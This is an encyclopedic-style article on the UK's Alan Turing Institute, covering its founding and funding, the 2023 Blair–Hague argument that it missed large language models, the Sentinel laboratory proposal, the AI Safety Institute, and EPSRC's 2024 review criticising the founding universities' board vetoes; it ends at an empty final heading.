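# Reviews and criticism of the Alan Turing Institute before the Turing 2.0 restructuring

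## How the institute was set up, funded and given its role

The Alan Turing Institute, known in the field as "the Turing", is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). It is a charity based at the British Library in London. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds research, founded it in 2015 with the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick and University College London (UCL). Its staff and affiliated academics do research, train data scientists, advise government departments and run joint projects with companies.

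In 2023 outside critics argued that the Turing had missed modern AI, and EPSRC organised an official five-year review of its work. Much of the argument goes back to choices that ministers, funders and universities made between 2013 and 2018 about the institute's purpose, funding, board membership and how many of its own staff it would have.

### The 2013 letter and the first money

The Council for Science and Technology, a group of experts who advise the Prime Minister on science, proposed the institute in *The Age of Algorithms*, a letter dated 7 June 2013. The Council made six recommendations. Five concerned skills, from the training of computing teachers to new master's degrees. In the last, it asked the government to work with universities and industry to create a national centre for algorithms and data science, and suggested the name "Alan Turing Centre".

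The council asked the centre to do research, build networks between universities, public services and business, give policymakers technical advice, attract leading researchers to the UK, train senior managers and move skills and technology out of the laboratory. It did not rank these jobs, and people have disagreed ever since about whether the Turing's main role is to do research or to bring other researchers together. The letter was about data. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in it, and machine learning appears once, in a list of possible postgraduate modules. The computer scientist Nick Jennings, who chaired the official review of the institute ten years later, was among the specialists the council thanked for advice.

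George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, took up the idea in his Budget of 19 March 2014. In *Plans for world class research centre in the UK* (2014), the government promised £42 million over five years for a data science institute. The Royal Society (2014) listed the money the same day as part of a £222 million package that also included doctoral training, cell therapy and graphene. According to the BBC's *Alan Turing Institute to be set up to research big data*, Osborne told the House of Commons that the aim was for Britain to lead "in the use of big data and algorithm research".

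An international peer review then picked the five universities, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Workshop series kick-starts operations of new UK Data Science Institute*. Each put in £5 million, Computer Weekly reported. Together, the universities therefore supplied £25 million of the £67 million that the founders committed at the start. Before the Turing announced its first research activities, it also had £10 million from the engineering charity Lloyd's Register Foundation and a research partnership with GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

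### A joint venture between a funder and five universities

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) funds the Turing through EPSRC, one of seven British research councils. Each council spends public money on research in a particular group of disciplines, and EPSRC's include mathematics and computer science. UKRI is the public body that brings together the councils, the university funder Research England and the innovation agency Innovate UK.

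EPSRC and the five universities set up the Turing together as a new organisation and became its members, according to its annual report for 2022–23 (Alan Turing Institute, 2023). This was unusual for a research council, which normally awards grants to universities and has no share in running them. The institute is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, which means that it has members instead of shareholders. The founders incorporated it on 26 March 2015 and five days later signed a joint venture agreement that set out how they would govern it.

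Under that agreement, each of the six founders could appoint one trustee. The founders could also choose an independent chair by unanimous decision, and their trustees could add further independent members. The founders' trustees always had to form a majority, and in 2022–23 the board had six of them and five independents. The agreement also allowed board members to veto decisions, a power that the official review later criticised. EPSRC was the largest funder, held a seat on the board and ran the 2023 review.

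### Who works for the Turing

For much of the Turing's life, most of the academics associated with it have had another employer, a pattern that began with the first fellowships. *Alan Turing Fellowships* (2015), a notice from the CPHC, the association of British computing professors, advertised posts for early-career researchers at the institute's base in the British Library. The posts were for three years, with the possibility of two more, and each fellow's legal employer would be one of the five founding universities.

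A looser and much larger scheme for established academics followed. Turing Fellows are senior university staff who spend only part of their time at the institute (University of Leeds, *Researchers secure Fellowships with The Alan Turing Institute*). The University of Southampton's *Turing Fellows Research Call 2021* limited applications to staff at the Turing's 13 partner universities. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported 400 fellows across the 13 universities, 33 of them at Oxford in more than 14 departments (*Oxford academics awarded Turing Fellowships*).

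The Turing has used secondment, a formal loan of a person's time, for particular projects. Its *Probabilistic programming call submission guidelines* (2023) required successful applicants to sign a secondment agreement before work began, with their university's consent. The Turing would recruit and employ any new full-time staff the project needed.

These arrangements gave a small institute access to many people. They also make its record hard to assess, because research by a Turing Fellow is also university research, and it is often unclear whether the work would have happened without the Turing. By 2023 the institute was shifting its spending towards its own staff, on whom it spent £22.6 million in 2022–23, up from £17.3 million the year before. Grants to the founding and partner universities fell from 40 per cent of its spending to 24 per cent, although one-off awards had inflated the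 earlier figure. The institute still paid universities about £11 million in 2022–23 and received £4 million from them.

### Core funding and other income

The £42 million was a little over £8 million a year. By 2022–23 the Turing's total income was £52.5 million, of which £28.7 million came from EPSRC. Research partners, such as companies and government agencies, provided another £10.6 million, and trading and investments brought in £6.9 million.

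Only part of EPSRC's money was core funding. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) defines this as money for the executive team, human resources, legal and IT services, rent and other running costs, plus some functions that support research. Outside partners are unlikely to pay for these, so without core funding there would be no institute to run their projects. The review panel put core funding at £15 million a year, which matches two items in the Turing's accounts for 2022–23: £10 million for core operating costs and £5 million for "ecosystem leadership", meaning its work with other organisations and its preparation for a new strategy. Most of the rest of EPSRC's money, £11.9 million, was for specific research programmes.

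The founding universities had by then stopped contributing to core funding but kept their seats on the board, which the panel found hard to justify.

### AI in 2017, more universities in 2018

The Turing began solely as a data science institute. Its original mission, recorded on the Oxford Internet Institute's page *Turing Institute*, was to make "great leaps in data science research in order to change the world". Its remit expanded to include AI in 2017. Later official accounts sometimes obscure this change. The government's retrospective, *How expert advice inspired the national centre for data science* (2026), says the Turing opened in 2015 as the national centre for both data science and AI.

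The Alan Turing Institute added AI to its remit in response to a recommendation made to the government, according to *Turing 2.0*, its 2023 strategy. The recommendation came from a review of the British AI industry by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti. The institute's accounts describe it less exactly as "a government recommendation", and the change is often attributed to a request from ministers. The distinction matters a little in assigning blame. Nobody had given the Turing the job of keeping up with AI in its first two years, but from 2017 it accepted the title of national institute for the subject.

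On 1 April 2018 the Turing began five-year partnerships with Birmingham, Bristol, Exeter, Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle, Queen Mary University of London and Southampton, which brought the number of universities involved to 13. The new partners had places on an advisory body, the University Partners Board, but did not become founders and could not appoint trustees.

Those partnerships ended on 31 March 2023. The Turing replaced them with a University Network open to every British university with an interest in the field, and 36 had joined by that June. It closed the University Partners Board at the same time. More universities could take part, but the right to appoint trustees stayed with the six founders.

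### The Turing 2.0 strategy

The Turing published its new five-year strategy in March 2023 at AI UK, its annual conference. The document is 66 pages long and sets three goals:

- to advance research and apply it to national and global problems
- to build skills in data science and AI
- to inform public debate about both.

In *The Alan Turing Institute* (2023), UKRI repeated these goals and added that the institute's role was to bring together the country's AI and data science researchers in partnership with EPSRC.

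Under the research goal, the strategy reorganised the Turing's work around three Grand Challenges: health, environment and sustainability, and defence and national security. These were broad problems in society, meant to give many separate projects a common direction. The institute chose problems that were significant for society or the economy, in fields that data science and AI could transform, and where the UK had an advantage that would let it lead. For health, the advantage was a combination of strong medical research, skilled data scientists, large sets of patient records and funders able to commit for years.

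Each Grand Challenge was to have at least three "missions", narrower targets that a group of projects could reach. The strategy gave only examples, such as diagnosing disease early, automatically defending critical computer networks and measuring changes in biodiversity. It left for later the choice of actual missions and the decision about which existing projects would stop.

The institute planned a modest role in basic research, building what it called a foundational capability "in support of the above grand challenges". It argued that basic research beyond this could be done in many places, and that the research councils were better placed to decide where the money should go. The strategy was to apply AI to chosen problems, and it included no plan to compete with the companies that were building the most capable systems.

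Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get little coverage in the 66-page document. One critic later counted a single mention, which is correct for the exact phrase. It appears on page 9, in a sentence of the introduction about how widespread and versatile the models had become. A fairer count would include related terms. ChatGPT is mentioned on page 10, in a passage about jobs. "Foundation models", the wider class of large, general-purpose models that includes language models, appear on page 43 in a list of technologies and on page 58 as an example of nationally significant research that the Turing might expand.

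That is still not much for a national AI institute writing a few months after the release of ChatGPT. None of the strategy's 17 objectives is about language models. Digital twins, computer models that mirror a physical object or system, were to have their own research cluster, with its own targets. However, a strategy is not a full record of what an institute does, and during 2022–23 the Turing also held events on foundation models and gave expert commentary on ChatGPT.

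The trustees approved the strategy after what the Alan Turing Institute called an extensive consultation, but they had no scientific advisory board at the time. The joint venture agreement provided for one, made up of international experts. The trustees had stood it down in 2021–22 and planned to re-form it only once the new strategy was published.

### Timeline, 2013 to April 2024

"Turing 2.0" has come to mean both the March 2023 strategy, which the Turing published before the official review began, and the restructuring that its managers carried out under the same name after the review. The restructuring involved project closures and job cuts. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the chair was still describing a "significant organisational transformation" that would leave the institute with fewer projects.

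| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2013 | The Council for Science and Technology recommends a national centre for algorithms and data science. |
| March 2014 | George Osborne announces the institute and £42 million over five years. |
| March 2015 | EPSRC and five universities incorporate the Turing and sign the joint venture agreement. |
| 2017 | The Turing adds AI to its remit. |
| April 2018 | Eight more universities become partners. |
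| March 2023 | The Turing publishes the Turing 2.0 strategy. The eight partnerships end. |
| May 2023 | The official review panel holds its first meeting. |
| Later in 2023 | Outside critics argue that the Turing has missed modern AI. |
| September 2023 | The panel gives draft findings to the Turing's chief executive and chair. |
| December 2023 | The panel completes its report. |
| March 2024 | The Chancellor announces £100 million for the Turing. |
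| April 2024 | EPSRC publishes the review. |

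## The case that the institute missed modern AI and should be replaced

In the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, British critics asked why the national institute for AI had contributed so little to the technology behind it. Martin Goodson, of the Royal Statistical Society's data science and AI section, called the Turing "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK" (quoted in *How not to build an AI Institute*, Muffett, 2025). In his view, British AI would have developed in much the same way without the Turing.

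Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, made a fuller case on 13 June 2023 in a report published by Blair's think tank, the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) sets out how the British state should respond to AI, from buying computing power to retraining civil servants. It discusses the Turing in only a few paragraphs, but recommends taking away the institute's AI work.

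### The argument against the Turing

Blair and Hague began by criticising the advice that ministers receive. They wrote that until ChatGPT was in the headlines, official channels had failed to notice the transformer, a 2017 design for neural networks (programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data), or its use in large language models. They added that the latest AI strategies of the Turing, the University of Cambridge and the government contained little or nothing on language models or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can. This criticism is fair of the Turing 2.0 strategy, which mentions language models only in passing, but it also applies to the government that the Turing was advising.

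Blair and Hague attributed the failure to a change in the science. For decades most researchers had regarded neural networks as unpromising, particularly in the UK. Opinion changed after 2012, when a network called AlexNet performed far better than earlier systems by running on graphics chips designed for video games. Private investment followed, and the leading work moved to companies that could afford the computing power. Many senior academics had made their careers in other methods. Blair and Hague concluded that these academics' expertise was "often not close to the international cutting edge", and that the government should stop relying solely on senior professors from the top universities. They wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council, its panel of outside advisers, and to listen more to technology companies.

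There is some support for this account. Muffett describes British computer science as strong in symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, and in probabilistic modelling. He finds that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, barely featured in leading universities' courses between 2018 and 2020. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge and a member of the AI Council, said that early machine learning researchers had found it very difficult to get money from EPSRC, which worked well "for established communities", and that European grants had kept him in academic life. If he is right, EPSRC, the Turing's main funder, deserves some of the blame because it was slow to back the field before the institute existed.

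Blair and Hague argued that a shortage of money could not fully explain the Turing's shortcomings, because Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and EleutherAI, a collective that builds and releases language models, had achieved a great deal in open-source AI on relatively low budgets. The Turing, by contrast, they wrote, had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge".

Blair and Hague argued that the Turing would need to change so many of its people to catch up with modern AI that it would be better to start again elsewhere. They based this argument on expertise and not on the partnership agreement, later a central complaint, that gave five universities seats on the Turing's board.

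Mila doesn't fit their argument well, however, because it was led by Yoshua Bengio, a university professor and one of the few researchers who still believed in neural networks when they were out of fashion. His example suggests that a public institute run by a senior academic could reach the frontier of AI research if it chose the right academic.

### What Blair and Hague proposed

The recommendation was to "wind down the Alan Turing Institute's AI function" and redirect the funding to a new laboratory. The Turing would survive and could concentrate on digital twins.

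Press reports blurred the difference between ending the Turing's AI work and replacing the whole institute. Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023) reported in its summary that the two men wanted to replace the Turing, and quoted them as writing that its "functions should be wound down", without the word "AI". The slip was understandable, because Blair and Hague themselves wrote that the new laboratory would fill the Turing's place in the UK, and digital twins were the only work they suggested the Turing should keep. All three Grand Challenges that the Turing had announced in March depended on AI, so ending only its AI work would still have ended most of its new strategy.

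They gave the new laboratory the working name Sentinel. It was to have three objectives:

- to develop ways of testing, interpreting and controlling advanced AI systems, and to work out how to regulate them at the same time
- to keep the government's understanding close to the frontier, so that it had a trusted source of advice
- to support alternatives to language models, especially algorithms that people could understand and control more easily.

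Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to understand the most capable AI systems, and to advance them only where safety improved too. It was not meant to be a British competitor to OpenAI. In time it would become international, loosely equivalent to the particle physics laboratory CERN, and act as the "brain" of a global AI regulator.

They also expected the new laboratory to fail unless it met certain conditions. A technical expert, perhaps the head of a leading company laboratory, should run it. It needed tight information security and the same legal freedoms as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder that the government had exempted from many of its usual rules. It also needed a great deal of money. As a guide, they put the annual budget of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns, at about £1 billion. They thought it better to fund nothing than a laboratory too small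 to matter globally.

The report had support among investors. Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain*, written by a member of the panel that launched the report, called it a "much-needed assessment" of how bodies such as the Turing had failed to deliver.

### The institute's replies

Adrian Smith, the Turing's director and president of the Royal Society, told Times Higher Education on the day of publication that the Tony Blair Institute had not consulted widely and that its comments on the Turing were "ill-informed". He said the Turing's role was to apply data science and AI to national problems, work with partners and bring together experts from across the country. He argued that the government needed a trusted adviser on AI more than ever, and asked it for significant investment in research.

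Smith was describing a different job from the one Blair and Hague had accused the Turing of failing to do. An institute can be good at applying AI and still be far from the frontier. On language models, Muffett quotes Smith as pointing to briefings for officials, training, roundtables and media commentary, all of which were responses to a technology that had already arrived.

Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor who directed the Turing's foundational AI research from 2022 to 2024, replied that "hindsight is a wonderful thing". Senior colleagues similarly argued that language models had surprised the whole world, so it was unfair to single out the Turing. They had a point about the speed of progress, which Blair and Hague themselves said was surprising some of the field's pioneers. But the models were already publicly known in 2019. As Muffett points out, British newspapers covered OpenAI's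 decision that year to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, and an annual industry survey called the *State of AI Report* discussed such systems. Wooldridge was also still doubtful after ChatGPT appeared, describing language models in 2023 as "prompt completion" and comparing them to the predictive text on a mobile phone.

Smith's successor, Jean Innes, who had joined in July, faced the criticism in Parliament on 12 September 2023, at the first hearing of a House of Lords inquiry into language models. Lord Lipsey, a committee member, said that people had long thought of the Turing as the "gold standard" but that he had noticed growing criticism of its sense of direction. He asked her to summarise the criticisms and answer them, and she asked to do only the second.

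"I do not accept the criticisms," she told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. "Our track record speaks for itself." She cited the Turing's defence and security work, including its position as MI5's first public partner, and a project with the University of Exeter and the national air traffic service to make air traffic control more resilient and less polluting. She also praised the new strategy.

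The defence example was a good one. Even Muffett, a severe critic, singles out the defence and security programme as a strength and reports that a security researcher at Google DeepMind called its policy centre "the best bit of Turing". But neither project was about language models, the subject of the inquiry. Innes had also weakened the appeal to hindsight earlier in the hearing by telling the committee that the models had "been current in the research community for some time".

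### How much money explains

By Blair and Hague's figure, DeepMind spent roughly 67 times as much each year as the Turing's core funding from EPSRC, which was about £15 million. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because core funding paid mainly for running costs, while DeepMind's budget covered its research. The Turing's total income, £52.5 million in 2022–23, is a better measure, and DeepMind's budget was about 19 times that amount.

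Developing even one leading model was also beyond the Turing's budget. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that builds open models, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had cost roughly $100 million to train and develop. That is more than five years of the Turing's core funding at the exchange rates of the time. Innes told the same hearing that most cutting-edge work was happening in company laboratories, and that no public institute could match their budgets for staff and computing by carrying on as before.

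Blair and Hague held that lack of money did not fully excuse the Turing, yet they thought replacing it would be pointless without resources on a scale it had never had. These positions are compatible only if useful work could be done on far less than DeepMind spent. They cited EleutherAI and Mila as evidence that it could, but did not give a budget for either alongside the claim. Brooks offered a better example. His company had adapted Llama 2, an open model from Meta, within days of its release, and for a time the result was the best-performing open language model in the world. He added that the government of Abu Dhabi had just paid for an open model that rivalled GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. A public body could therefore take part in the field without spending £1 billion a year, if it had the right staff and access to computing.

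The Turing's community may have had an early chance to build a large language model. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, had worked with the institute since before it opened. In his slides for a talk, *Ten Years of Turing* (Crowcroft, 2025), he recalls that Edinburgh was "denied chance to do first LLM a decade ago". The plan needed text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. He says the reason for the refusal was the "cost of storage" for a few terabytes of this text, which would have fitted on a handful of ordinary hard drives.

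Crowcroft's story weakens the claim that British academics did not see language models coming, since some at Edinburgh, a founding university, apparently wanted to build one around 2015. It also weakens the defence that only a giant budget would have helped. But the story is a single line on a slide written ten years later, and Crowcroft does not name the person or body that refused. The project would not have produced an early ChatGPT, because the transformer was still two years away. At most, Edinburgh would have gained experience in training models on very large collections of text, which the country later lacked.

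Crowcroft also regrets that the Turing lacked its own computing power, which would have let it "be a lab too", and that it got money "in dribs and drabs" instead of long-term funding like that of national institutes in France and Germany.

### Building models and warning ministers

Critics have often combined two complaints. Chalmers (2025), writing in UnHerd, says that the Turing had little impact on the UK's AI industry and research, and that it failed to prepare the government for major changes in technology. These complaints need different evidence. Nobody had given the Turing the task of building a leading model, which takes computing power on an industrial scale. But a few people who read the research and were willing to raise the alarm could have warned ministers that such models were coming. The second complaint is more damaging because technical advice to policymakers had been part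 of the plan for the institute since 2013.

The evidence that the institute missed modern AI is fairly strong up to the end of 2022. Muffett says that the Turing's output did not mention language models until early 2023, and that the AI Council left them out of its 2021 roadmap. An anonymous former government insider also criticises the quality of the Turing's help, saying that it took 18 months to produce a piece of Covid analysis that a competent team could have finished in one month, and that the analysis was useless by then.

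The Turing was late to language models, but after ChatGPT it moved faster than its critics acknowledged. On 23 February 2023 it held a symposium on language models that drew about 350 people, according to BCS IRSG's *Alan Turing Institute Conference on LLMs February 2023* (2023), a report for the British Computer Society's information retrieval group. The audience seemed to include "the entire UK machine learning research community". Muffett emphasises that the Turing's annual conference the next month had only one talk on generative AI, by the well-known sceptic Gary Marcus, but does not mention the seven talks at the symposium. The AI Council also drew on the Turing's foundation models programme in a memo to the government about language models. The programme had been consulting public bodies and companies, and its work pointed to a need for a large computing resource and for research on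 how to build such models.

Responsibility for the earlier silence was also shared. The AI Council's minutes of 21 June 2023 show that the panel Blair and Hague wanted to abolish included both Smith, the Turing's director, and Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at DeepMind. Having someone from a leading company on the panel was evidently not enough to make its advice timely, which weakens the view that ministers had simply been listening to the wrong professors.

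Some academics disagreed about what ministers most needed to hear. In a letter to the science secretary a week before the Blair–Hague report, Lawrence (2023), a senior AI fellow at the Turing, warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats" and urged the government to concentrate on using technology to serve citizens and on strengthening existing regulators. Given these priorities, the institute was right to work on air traffic control and explaining automated decisions, though it could still have told ministers that language models were improving quickly.

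### How far the AI Safety Institute became Sentinel

The government kept the Turing's AI function and awarded the institute another £100 million in 2024, but it built the new capability elsewhere. It launched the Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, two months before Blair and Hague published their proposal for Sentinel. The proposal may have encouraged ministers, but they had already begun. They soon renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, under the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and it grew into the AI Safety Institute, which the government announced at an international summit on AI safety in November 2023.

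As Hogarth described it, the taskforce had aims close to Sentinel's first two objectives. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that companies had been "marking their own homework" on safety, and that the state needed its own experts to test their models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He reported to the Prime Minister and the science secretary. When he arrived, the department had one researcher with a background in machine learning. Eleven weeks later he had ten people with experience at the frontier, some of whom could have earned ten times as much in industry, and Bengio was on his advisory board. The team was small by DeepMind's standards and Hogarth assembled it quickly, which makes it harder to argue that the Turing could not have kept a similar group in the years before.

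The AI Safety Institute continued this work. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes its researchers as looking for current and future dangers in AI models, without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. It otherwise fell short of the proposal. Ministers put it inside a government department, without the independence that Blair and Hague had thought essential, and gave it no legal power to make companies hand over their models. It was a national body rather than the core of an international regulator. Hogarth's plans for the taskforce had also left out Sentinel's third objective, the search for safer alternatives to language models.

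## The official review and the dispute over university control

The official review of the Turing, one of the regular reviews that UKRI requires of every institute it funds, began a month before Blair and Hague published their report. The reviewers asked whether the institute did good work, whom it served and whether its management was sound. They did not ask whether it had missed modern AI, and the words "language model" do not appear in their report, which EPSRC published in April 2024. Their most serious criticism was that five universities had too much control over a national body.

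### How the review worked

Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired a panel with six other external members. They were Julia Black of the London School of Economics, Alistair Fitt, vice-chancellor of Oxford Brookes University, Jonathan Legh-Smith of the industry group UKQuantum, Sarah Sharples, chief scientific adviser at the Department for Transport, and two scientists from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), Patrick Baker and Veronica Bowman. The panel listed none of them as working for a founding university, but Baker and Bowman's employer, Dstl, had an interest in the institute as one of its defence partners.

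The panel first met on 10 May 2023 and completed its report on 20 December. It read documents supplied by the Turing and interviewed about 60 people, more than half of whom worked for the institute or sat on its board or advisory groups. The others included people from companies that worked with it, British and foreign academics, and officials. At least four panel members had to attend each interview with someone connected to the Turing, and at least two had to attend the other interviews. Meanwhile, two teams at UKRI audited the institute's governance and its use of grant money, and the panel took their findings into account.

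EPSRC called the panel independent but was closely involved in its work throughout. Kedar Pandya, an EPSRC executive director, advised the panel. He was also the senior responsible owner, the official who would receive the panel's advice on funding and act on it. EPSRC staff served as the secretariat and authorised each version of the text. The institute's founders and funders included EPSRC, so the review was partly an assessment of EPSRC's own investment and of arrangements it had agreed to. There is no evidence that Pandya softened or hardened any finding, and the panel criticised EPSRC for funding the institute one year at a time.

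### What the panel praised

The panel reported "strong evidence" of high-quality research with practical effects. It praised Project Bluebird, the air traffic control work that Innes had described to Parliament, for producing the world's first AI system able to control a section of airspace in live trials. It also valued the Research Engineering Group, the Turing's team of research software specialists. EPSRC's report described this group and another that develops shared tools and working practices as a resource that "no university and few commercial firms could match".

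The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a policy centre that the Turing launched in 2022, impressed the panel by bringing policymakers together with researchers from many disciplines. The panel gave it as an example of additionality, meaning work that a single university could not or would not do. Another example was a laboratory that the Turing ran with the Royal Statistical Society. The laboratory brought in experts from around the country to answer the government's questions about Covid-19.

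Some people outside the institute told the panel that the Turing duplicated university research, while others disagreed. The panel concluded only that not all of the institute's programmes added something new, and asked it to explain when it was the right body to do a piece of work. The Turing also gave the panel a list of its achievements, headed "Jewels in the Crown". The list is a useful description, but it is weak evidence because the institute supplied it.

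### Four requirements of a national institute

The people the panel interviewed disagreed about what a "national institute" was. The panel left a full definition to the government and research funders, but said that the national institute for data science and AI should:

- bring together the best people and organisations in the whole field, including those that are not its partners
- be independent and impartial, with a board that protects its independence
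- represent the UK internationally and deal with researchers and governments abroad
- have a defined role towards the British government and a clear register of interests.

The Turing did best at representing the UK. Foreign interviewees spoke well of its reputation, although British interviewees were less confident that it could represent the country. In the UK, some researchers felt "disenfranchised", and potential partners complained of bureaucracy and of not knowing whom to approach.

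Some government departments trusted the Turing's advice, while others told the panel that the institute could not always work at the speed they needed. This is consistent with the anonymous complaint about the late Covid analysis. But the panel did not blame only the Turing. It wrote that if ministers wanted advice to be one of the institute's main jobs, they and the funders had to tell it so. Giving advice on a large scale would also require different staffing and much more money than EPSRC's core grant.

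### The founders' vetoes

The panel's main criticism concerned the institute's independence. Under the founding agreement, every board member could veto decisions, and trustees took part in operational decisions that managers would normally make. According to EPSRC's report, this had sometimes slowed decisions and made change difficult. The panel also saw a risk that the founding universities would be over-represented, and said other academics already considered the institute closed to them.

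The five founding universities had originally paid for their influence, each contributing £1 million in the year to March 2020 (Alan Turing Institute, 2021). In October 2020 the institute agreed to reduce the contribution to £300,000 for each university partner, and by the time of the review the founders were paying nothing towards core funding. The panel acknowledged their "immense contribution" in the early years, but argued that their money had been tied to the first round of public investment and so gave them no claim to control over later rounds. It wanted a board with a wider membership and no vetoes.

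The argument is sound in principle, but the panel gave little evidence of actual harm and named no decision that a university had blocked. EPSRC's own trustee also had a veto, so the universities could not have forced a decision on the main funder. The more practical difficulty was that the founders would have to agree to give up their own powers, so the panel made a new governance structure one of its four conditions for further core funding.

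UKRI's governance auditors were less critical. They gave the Turing "moderate assurance", which means some improvements are required, and found that it had "a good governance system". They approved of its approach to risk, suggested it might benefit from an internal auditor, and said it needed to negotiate changes to its constitution with the founders. They also advised EPSRC to set out more clearly what it expected the institute to report, which would ease tensions between the two.

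The panel described the audit's main findings as similar to its own, yet it wanted the governance structure to "change fundamentally". This difference arose mostly because the auditors examined whether the board had proper systems for managing risk, keeping control and reporting, while the panel was more concerned with whose interests the board represented. A board that supervises competently may still be unsuitable for a national institute. The other audit, of how the Turing accounted for grants, was more critical.

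Public accounts of the review differed in tone too. The Times Higher Education headline, *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (2024), was blunter than most of the panel's report. UKRI's official announcement, *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, emphasised the institute's value, referred to governance in one sentence and did not mention the vetoes.

### Competition for grants

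Several academics told the panel that the Turing offered to bring universities together but also bid against them for grants and contracts. They worried that this distorted the research system. The concern was reasonable, because EPSRC paid many of the Turing's running costs and the Turing could bid as the national institute.

The panel asked EPSRC and the Turing to agree when the institute could enter UKRI's funding competitions, but did not propose banning it from them. It also asked the Turing to state its position on bidding for public research money. It advised UKRI and EPSRC not to reuse the model they had used to set up the Turing, there or elsewhere, "without understanding the implications of such a choice". This advice was cautiously worded, but it was a criticism of EPSRC as well as the universities, because EPSRC had chosen the partners and signed the agreement.

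### A harsher critique in 2025

*How not to build an AI Institute* criticises the Turing's record on language models. Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine Works in Progress, wrote the essay and published it in his newsletter, Chalmermagne, in spring 2025. Alec Muffett reposted it on his blog that May.

Chalmers went further than the panel. He thought it was a mistake to hand a national institute to any universities. The Turing's part-time academics often worked there for no more than a couple of days a week. A former staff member told him that they were "a set of sole traders" with little reason to collaborate, and that some treated the place as "a fancy coffee room". Chalmers concluded that the institute could not develop a research culture or skills of its own.

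Chalmers also described a conflict of interest. He wrote that each partner university's liaison director was really there to win as much of the Turing's money as possible for that university. The founders were in effect both customers and suppliers. He argued that the pressure to bring in money had turned the Turing into a subsidised consultancy, which forecast demand for British Airways flights and improved Android game recommendations for Samsung. Companies could have paid academics or consultants directly for such work.

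Most of Chalmers's sources were anonymous, and some were former staff who may have had grievances. His financial claim is easier to check. He wrote that in 2019 the five founders paid £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants, while the newer partners paid £8 million and received less than £4 million. The table compares his figures with the Turing's accounts. The amounts awarded are totals of the grants listed for each university.

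| Millions of pounds | Founders paid | Founders awarded | Newer partners paid | Newer partners awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, "2019" | 5.0 | 9.8 | 8.0 | under 4 |
| Accounts, year to March 2020 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Accounts, year to March 2021 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Chalmers's figures for contributions match the accounts for the year to March 2020, but his figures for grants do not. In the accounts, the founders still did better than the newer partners, but by a much smaller margin than he reported. He may have used figures for the year to March 2019, the eight newer universities' first as partners, when they had had little time to win grants. His grant figures remain unconfirmed.

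The following year's figures fit his argument better. The founders were awarded about three times what they paid in, and the newer partners about two-thirds of what they paid in. The figure for the newer partners may be slightly too low because the accounts do not list Bristol separately. But even if Bristol received all of the £1.4 million in the "other" category, the newer partners would have been awarded less than they contributed.

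Single-year figures are a poor guide, however, because the Alan Turing Institute recorded the whole expected cost of a grant in the year of the award, even if the work would last three years. Two newcomers, Exeter and Leeds, were awarded £2.2 million and £1.8 million in the year to March 2020, more than every founder except Warwick. In a separate note on dealings with its members, the institute reported that grants to the founders that year totalled £4.9 million, almost exactly what they had paid in. It did not explain why this was so much lower than the £8 million in its list of grants.

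The founding universities had to do research in return for their grants, so the money was not profit, although Chalmers wrote that the founders "handsomely profited". He explains later in the essay that research councils typically pay only 80 per cent of the full cost of university research, and universities have to find the rest. The accounts show that the founders had an advantage in winning the Turing's money, but not that they used their seats on the board to get it.

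Chalmers also overstated the universities' formal power in 2025 when he wrote that the five held a majority on the board. In 2022–23 they needed EPSRC's trustee for a majority, and the institute had revised its constitution about a year before he published.

### The case for the partnership

Companies that worked with the Turing liked being able to reach many universities through one institute. Several industrial and foreign partners described it to the panel as a "one-stop shop", where one contact would put together a project with researchers from several universities. Without it, a company overseas would have had to find and negotiate with each university separately. The panel called this an asset for the country, but wanted the institute to go further and help universities form partnerships that could continue without it.

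This is a good answer to Chalmers, since the Turing could offer such a service only because academics kept their university posts. It answers the panel less well, because an institute can introduce companies to universities across the country without giving five of them a veto.

Crowcroft, the Cambridge computer scientist, agreed with parts of both criticisms. In his 2025 talk he called the original set-up "exclusive, and fragmented at same time". It was exclusive because it left out most universities, and fragmented because the member universities did not form a single institution. He would have included every university from the start and not centred the institute in London. The Turing later became more inclusive, and by 2025 Chalmers counted more than 60 universities in its network.

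Crowcroft also criticised the review, saying that it came two years late and that its report was "badly ambiguous". The institute was founded in 2015, so it could have expected a five-year review before 2023. For the last couple of years of the wait, EPSRC gave it core funding only one year at a time, which the panel acknowledged prevented long-term planning.

The charge of ambiguity is also fair in places. The panel wrote in its summary that the governance structure needed to "evolve", but in the main text that it needed to change fundamentally. It also reported both views on whether a single university could have done the Turing's research and did not choose between them, though it was much clearer about the vetoes.

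### Two meanings of a national institute

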